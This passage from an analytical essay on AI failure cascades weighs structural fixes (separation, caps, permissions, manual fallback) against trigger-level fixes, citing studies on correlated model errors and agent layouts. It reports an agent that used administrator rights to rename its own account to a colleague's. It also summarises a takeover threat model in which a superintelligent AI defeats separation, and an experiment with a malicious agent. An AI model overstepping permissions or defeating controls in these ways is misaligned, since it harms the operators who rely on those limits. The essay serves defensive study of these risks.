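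If harm is proportional to the number of topplings, the controller can't reduce it. If large cascades cost disproportionately more, the controller should allow small ones, and Noël and colleagues find an intermediate frequency that minimises the expected cost for many combinations of costs. Cajueiro and Andrade (2013), in *Controlling self-organized criticality in sandpile models*, deliberately set off avalanches at places close to toppling. This made very large avalanches less likely, though the benefit must be weighed against the cost of the intervention.

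In such a system, strengthening every node would not be a lasting structural fix, because the number of grains a node can hold doesn't appear in the balance equation. The pile would only take on more sand before it returned to the same average. Raising ε, which lets load leave more easily, lowers the average permanently, and doubling it halves the average. If access is what builds up in AI agents, the equivalent might be permissions that expire on a fixed date.

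Nobody has shown that AI deployment is self-organised critical, so this is a warning about one possibility. Preventing triggers achieves little only if failures alone remove the load, as in the forest-fire model. If a company reviews its agents' access every quarter, those reviews also remove load, so preventing triggers should reduce harm roughly in proportion.

### A catastrophe without precedent

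The calculations so far assume that failures repeat. An irreversible catastrophe, such as one that killed everyone or permanently ended human control over AI, could happen only once, so no record of past incidents gives its probability.

The absence of an event from the record is only weak evidence that it is rare. If something hasn't happened in four years, the usual statistical rule excludes, with 95% confidence, only rates above about 0.75 a year. The absence is arguably even weaker evidence for an event that nobody would survive, because no one would be left to record it.

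Extrapolating from smaller failures is no more reliable. In the earlier example, a power law and a lognormal were similar within the range of the data but diverged widely beyond it. For an incident 10,000 times larger than the size that one in 1,000 incidents exceeds, the power law gives a probability about a million times higher than the lognormal does. If a catastrophe had a different cause from the smaller failures, neither curve would describe its probability.

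The systems also change while the data accumulate. Trout and colleagues say that the length of the tasks AI agents can complete alone doubles about every four months. If that rate held for two years, the oldest incidents in a two-year record would come from agents whose longest tasks were a 64th as long as today's. *The Unfolding and Control of Network Cascades* notes more generally that large cascades matter most but are so rare that statistics on them are inherently limited.

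Patching AI systems after each incident offers no protection against a failure that permits no recovery, because developers could not learn from it afterwards either. Bronson and colleagues write that metastable failures look like "black swan events" because nothing in the past points to them. Engineers now understand these failures because services recovered and the failures happened again. Developers who patch AI systems after each incident rely on the same process.

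The case for structural fixes is strongest when a failure could be irreversible. Limiting what any AI system can reach doesn't require anyone to foresee the trigger or estimate its probability. Making triggers rarer only delays a catastrophe that remains possible. If the yearly chance of catastrophe is 1%, the chance over 50 years is 39%, and halving the yearly chance still leaves 22%. A limit that kept every failure reversible would remove this risk, provided it held in all circumstances.

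The opposing argument is that such a limit may not hold, and that the catastrophe may have one recognisable cause. Kasirzadeh (2024), in *Two Types of AI Existential Risk*, calls this the "decisive" hypothesis. In its usual form, a single superintelligent system with harmful goals gains control of computing, energy and manufacturing, and can reach every important part of society. Separating systems would offer little protection if the AI could defeat the separation. The best fix would then be to prevent that one cause. For this hypothesis, Kasirzadeh recommends international monitoring of advanced AI development, strict protocols and emergency plans, as with nuclear weapons.

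Her alternative is the "accumulative" hypothesis that many smaller harms weaken society until an ordinary shock causes an irreversible collapse. In her example, set in 2040, a cyberattack by AI shuts down power grids on three continents. Societies can't recover because years of manipulation, surveillance and lost jobs have destroyed trust and stability. She recommends that separate bodies monitor different sectors and share what they find, much as financial regulators watch for risks that build up across banks.

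This second hypothesis seems to support structural fixes, since the final trigger could be almost anything. But it also implies that small failures matter, contrary to the argument from heavy tails. Small avalanches in a sandpile release load, whereas small failures in Kasirzadeh's scenario add to it, so preventing them one at a time would make the catastrophe less likely. Her scenario is a thought experiment, and it can't show whether small AI failures would mostly add load or release it. They might erode trust, prompt repairs before something worse happens, or do both in different parts of society.

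The size of a very large but survivable loss depends on the response as well as the failure. Trout and colleagues estimate that, in the worst case, a catastrophe with about $100 billion in direct damage could cost several trillion dollars in lost output if it caused an economic slowdown and insurers suddenly withdrew their cover. They propose government guarantees and a shared insurer for AI developers. These absorbing measures could greatly reduce the loss even if nobody knew α or the trigger, but they would be useless after a catastrophe that left nobody to compensate.

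## Structural fixes for deployed AI systems

A company that wants to limit its largest AI failures can use several models, separate its systems, cap what its agents may do or keep people ready to take over. Researchers have tested some of these measures on AI, mostly with benchmarks and small test systems.

### Using several models

If a company uses several models, a faulty update to one affects only the work that depends on that model. The company may also want a second model to check the first one's answers, but this works only if the two make different mistakes, and they often make the same ones.

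*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared 71 models on multiple-choice questions with three wrong answers each. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with a third of the time if they had picked at random. Across 349 models on another set of questions, the figure was 42%, compared with 13% for random picks. Models from the same company agreed more often, and so did accurate models from different companies. Some of this agreement probably arises because one wrong answer is more plausible than the others. Whatever the reason, adding a second model gives less protection than it would if the models' errors were independent.

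Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, estimate how much less. If the errors of n models have an average correlation of r, the models give about as much evidence as

n / (1 + (n − 1)r)

models with unrelated errors. They asked GPT-5.6, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 which of two answers was better, and r was 0.56, so the three models were worth 1.4. As n grows, the formula approaches 1/r, so at this correlation even a thousand models would be worth less than two. *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) found much the same for estimation questions, where answers from 30 different small models were worth 1.65 independent ones.

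Each of the three leading models was wrong about 8% of the time. A checker with the same error rate would miss 8% of the first model's mistakes if the two models' errors were unrelated, but about 60% if their errors were correlated at r = 0.56.

Buying the checker from another company may not help. Hossain and colleagues found that leading models from different companies shared about as many errors as three models from Google did. In *Do More Roles or Larger Models Improve LLM Fact-Checking?* (2026), using a checker from a different model family did not reduce the errors it shared with the model it was checking. Errors were much less correlated between leading models and small open models (r = 0.07), but the small models were also wrong more often. On one data set, a majority vote of 11 mixed models was right 91.5% of the time, compared with 93.3% for the three leading models alone, but on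 another the mixed group did better. *Smart Alone, Blind Together* (2026) adds that some cases are hard for every model, which mixing models can't change.

*Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) concludes that reliability has to come from better models or from giving models the legal sources, rather than from voting. A majority vote of 15 models got 84.3% of the questions right, while the best single model got 90.5%. The 15 models averaged 75%, so voting was still a good deal better than picking a model at random.

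Shared judgements also affect the people the models assess. Kim, Garg and colleagues simulated 20 employers that each interviewed a quarter of the applicants. If the employers had chosen at random, about 0.3% of applicants would have got no interview anywhere. When each employer ranked applicants with a randomly chosen language model, about 20% got none. Some of those applicants may have been unsuitable for the job, so shared errors may not explain the whole difference.

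All these measurements concern wrong answers. A power cut or a faulty update at one provider does not necessarily affect another, so a model that is a poor checker may still be a good backup during an outage.

### Separation, caps and halts

*Compound AI System Reliability* classified 150 incidents and also tested safeguards that limit how failures spread. The researchers built a system with six components, including a search tool and a language model. They introduced 23 kinds of fault, 100 times each, with and without each safeguard.

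| Safeguard | Effect in the test system | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Circuit breaker, which cuts off a component after five errors in 30 seconds | Failures reached 0.4 components on average, down from 3.8 | 30 seconds of fallback answers each time |
| Isolation, which gives each component its own memory and request quota | Failures affected 28% of requests, down from 78% | 18% more memory at peak |
| Quality gate, which checks an output before passing it on | Caught 73% of silent failures | 0.12 seconds per request |
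| Typed interface, which rejects data in the wrong format | 92% fewer failures from mismatched data | 0.005 to 0.015 seconds per transfer |

Circuit breakers and isolation are structural fixes, while a typed interface is mainly a trigger-level one. The typed interface achieved the largest reduction, 92%, but the percentages measure different things. Mismatched data and similar faults between components caused 16% of the 150 incidents, so preventing 92% of those incidents would prevent about 15% of the total. A circuit breaker could contain the 34% of incidents in which failures grew as they spread. The researchers didn't measure financial losses, so the results can't show which safeguard saves more money.

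They also report that systems with at least three safeguards recovered in 8.4 minutes on average, compared with 28.7 minutes for systems with only basic monitoring. Many companies already have better protection than basic monitoring, such as programs that wait longer after each failed attempt before retrying, so they would probably gain less from adding safeguards.

A circuit breaker that counts error messages won't react to a wrong answer, because the model usually reports no error. Staged rollout has the same weakness. Sending an update to a small group of computers first, as CrowdStrike now does, quickly exposes a crash, but a silent failure can go unnoticed for days. A company that tests a new model on 1% of its customers for one day could easily miss such a failure and then release the model to everyone.

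Caps limit the damage even when nobody notices the failure. In one of the 150 incidents, a program retried a failed step all weekend and ran up $2,400 in charges. A $200 cap would have stopped it early, without anyone having to foresee the malformed reply that started the loop. But if 1,000 agents have the same fault and each has a $200 cap, they can still lose $200,000 together. The company also needs a cap on all its agents combined, although reaching it would stop the healthy agents too. Automatic halts have a similar drawback, as stock exchanges found when they paused some securities while related ones kept trading.

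Narrower permissions can prevent actions that no developer thought to forbid. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Wang, Wen and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent in a simulated software company that had to ask a colleague a question. The agent was logged in as an administrator. It gave its own account the colleague's name, sent the question to someone else and spent 81 turns waiting for a reply. Without administrator rights, it couldn't have renamed the account.

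An undo function on its own would fix only some failures. Wang and colleagues had Claude analyse 95 failed runs by groups of agents. Restoring the agents to their state before the first error would have been enough in 35 of them. In 56, the fault was in a plan or policy that the agents would have followed again.

### How agents are connected

The layout of a group of agents determines which agents can pass errors to which others. Zhu, Tian and colleagues (2026) write in *The Path to Self-Evolving Clinical Systems*, a review of medical AI agents, that a group's resilience to cascading errors depends on its layout rather than on the accuracy of each agent. They say that groups sharing one pool of information are the most vulnerable, while decentralised groups absorb local errors.

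The experiment they cite supports only part of this. In *MedSentry*, Chen, Zhen and colleagues (2025) replaced one agent in a group of five with a malicious one and scored the safety of the result. The decentralised layout was more resilient than the shared pool, which was highly vulnerable. But all the agents used GPT-4o by default, so the comparison can't show whether layout matters more than accuracy. A malicious agent that invents evidence may also do more damage than one that makes a mistake.

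Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *When Messages Go Wrong*, varied the layout and the model in more than 29,000 runs, and deliberately dropped, delayed or damaged messages between agents. Groups with a flat layout completed 53% of their tasks, compared with about 3% for groups arranged in a sequence or a hierarchy. Switching to the flat layout rescued 19% to 27% of failed runs, while switching models rescued at most 4.5%. The test favours changing the layout over changing the model, because even an excellent model can't use information that never arrives. Nearly all of the flat layout's advantage came in runs with faults in the last step, when the agent making the final decision could still get the evidence another way.

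A central coordinator can also limit errors. *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025) reports that errors grew 17.2-fold when agents worked separately and nobody checked them, but only 4.4-fold when a coordinator checked their work. However, a coordinator also creates a single point where a lost message can ruin the task. On planning tasks, every kind of group did at least 39% worse than a single agent, so it may be best to use a single agent for those tasks.

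A model in *From Spark to Fire* (2026) relates layout to the agents' ability to correct themselves. Suppose that at each step an agent picks up an error from a given neighbour with probability β, and an agent that has the error corrects it with probability δ. A small error initially spreads if

βΛ > δ,

where Λ, the largest eigenvalue of the network's connection matrix, measures how densely the agents are connected. If ten agents all read each other's output, Λ is 9. If nine of them communicate only with a coordinator, Λ is 3. With β at 0.05 and δ at 0.3, the error spreads in the first group (0.45 is more than 0.3) and dies out in the second (0.15 is less). But when the researchers fitted the model to real agents with a coordinator, δ was zero and the error eventually reached every agent. If agents never correct an error, removing connections only slows it down, unless it splits the group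 completely.

### Manual fallback and spare capacity

Jackson (2026) argues in *Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance*, published by the research organisation RAND, for preparing for AI failures as well as trying to prevent them. Jackson recommends that people keep some money in an account their AI agent can't reach, and that companies plan for AI failures as they do for power cuts. Jackson also recommends that operators of power grids and other infrastructure be able to return to manual control, and that data centres be able to cut off one customer's misbehaving AI without shutting down everyone else's.

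Jackson acknowledges that manual systems can be less efficient and cost money to maintain. They can also lack the capacity to take over the AI's work. Suppose AI answers 9,000 of an insurer's 10,000 daily calls and staff answer the rest. If the AI fails, the staff can handle only a tenth of the calls. Keeping ten times as many staff would cancel much of the saving from AI, so the insurer should decide in advance which calls are urgent. A fallback also won't help if it relies on records the AI has corrupted.

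Jackson also argues that resilience gives countries and companies a competitive advantage. In his illustration, a country that adopts advanced AI later but whose AI incidents cost 5% less eventually overtakes the leader. This result depends on his assumption that incident costs nearly equal AI's benefits. If AI brings in $100 billion a year and incidents cost $98 billion, a 5% cut in those costs raises the net gain from $2 billion to $6.9 billion. If incidents cost $10 billion, the same cut raises it only from $90 billion to $90.5 billion.

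### The case for trigger-level fixes

Tests, filters and retraining are often cheap, and a company can make one team responsible for them. The team can run the same test before and after a repair to see whether the error is gone. A typed interface, for example, takes a fraction of a second to run and needs no agreement with other companies.

Some structural fixes do need such agreement. Each bank has good reason to choose the most accurate model, but if they all choose the same one, a single defect can affect them all. No bank can solve this alone, and a bank that picks a less accurate model for the sake of diversity puts itself at a disadvantage. Jackson describes a related "weakest-link problem", in which companies hesitate to pay for protection because failures may still reach them from less careful partners.

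But that problem can weaken trigger-level fixes more than structural ones. Suppose 21 connected companies each have a 5% chance per year of a failure that spreads to all of them. Every company faces a 66% chance each year of at least one such failure. If one company prevents all of its own failures, its risk falls only to 64%. It would gain much more by limiting what its partners' agents can do in its systems, and it can do that without their consent.

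Safeguards can also cause accidents. In *Normal Accidents*, the sociologist Charles Perrow argued that serious accidents are inevitable in systems whose parts interact in ways nobody can foresee and whose failures spread too fast for anyone to step in. Jackson expects AI agents to worsen both problems in systems that already have them. Perrow's theory gives a reason to be wary of adding parts, including safety devices, though it doesn't predict how often such accidents will happen.

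Wang and colleagues found a case of a safeguard disrupting an agent system. In 26 of 58 failed runs, the model provider's content filter shut down the coordinating agent, and the surrounding software then returned a final answer that no agent had written. They looked only at failed runs, so the figure doesn't measure how often the filter disrupts successful ones. A content filter is a trigger-level fix, so structural fixes aren't the only ones that carry this risk. Among structural fixes, removing a permission or a connection usually makes a system simpler, while adding a monitor or a coordinator makes it more complicated.

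### Whether to regulate models or systems

Much AI safety work tries to make each model behave well. In the Collective Intelligence Project's *The AI Safety Paradox*, an engineer at the organisation argues that this can make systems more dangerous. A model is like a bank teller who follows every rule but can't see that a transaction is part of a larger fraud. Banks catch such frauds with transaction limits and audits rather than relying on perfect tellers. The engineer claims that when a chatbot refuses to write malicious code, developers feel safe enough to skip security controls, and recommends limiting the computing, network access and data available to AI.

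The essay gives no evidence that developers skip controls for this reason. Jackson puts more weight on how organisations deploy AI than on how developers build it, but in a survey he cites, only a fifth of companies said they had mature governance for autonomous agents. If safety depended on each company setting good limits, many would fail to do so. A developer that improves a model improves it for all its customers, and a regulator can supervise a few developers more easily than thousands of users.

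The better place to intervene also depends on how the harm happens. A bank can limit the losses from a badly trained agent by capping how much it may transfer. But if a chatbot tells someone to take a dangerous dose of a medicine, the harm comes from the answer itself, so the developer has to train the model to answer safely or someone has to filter its answers.

### Measuring whether a fix worked

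Counting large failures takes too long to show whether a structural fix works. Suppose an operator has two large failures a year and a fix halves that rate. The operator would need more than 20 years of records from before the fix, and as many from after it, to have an 80% chance of detecting the change at the 5% significance level.

Operators can measure spread much faster by planting harmless errors in a test copy of the system and counting how many further errors each one directly causes. With 400 planted errors, they could estimate the average, called the branching ratio, to within about 0.1. If the ratio fell from 0.9 to 0.6, the average cascade would shrink from 10 errors to 2.5. The planted errors should resemble real ones, since some kinds spread more easily than others.

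| Fix | What to measure | How the result could mislead |
|---|---|---|
| A second model as checker | Share of the first model's mistakes that the second misses | Test questions may be easier than real cases |
| Separation or a new layout | Further errors that each planted error causes | The test copy may lack some real connections |
| Caps and permissions | Largest loss that all agents together could cause | Staff may raise the limits later |
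| Manual fallback | Share of urgent work that staff complete with the AI switched off | Staff may have prepared for the drill |

A company could also introduce a new limit in a randomly chosen half of its departments and compare them with the rest. This would separate the effect of the limit from that of a better model released in the same month. The company should also keep counting its agents and their permissions, because managers may respond to a safer system by giving the agents more to do.

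Only a regulator can easily measure exposure across a whole industry. It could ask hospitals, banks and power companies which models their essential services depend on, then add up the answers by provider. To find out whether two models are likely to fail together, it could use the method in *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (Tieman and Markou, 2026), which uses a file-compression program to compare the text that models produce and needs no access to their inner workings. Among the 38 models tested, the pairs with the least similar text had about half as much excess agreement on wrong answers as the most similar pairs. Tieman and Markou haven't yet tested whether choosing models this way makes a system more reliable, so a regulator should also switch off one provider in an exercise and see which services keep running.
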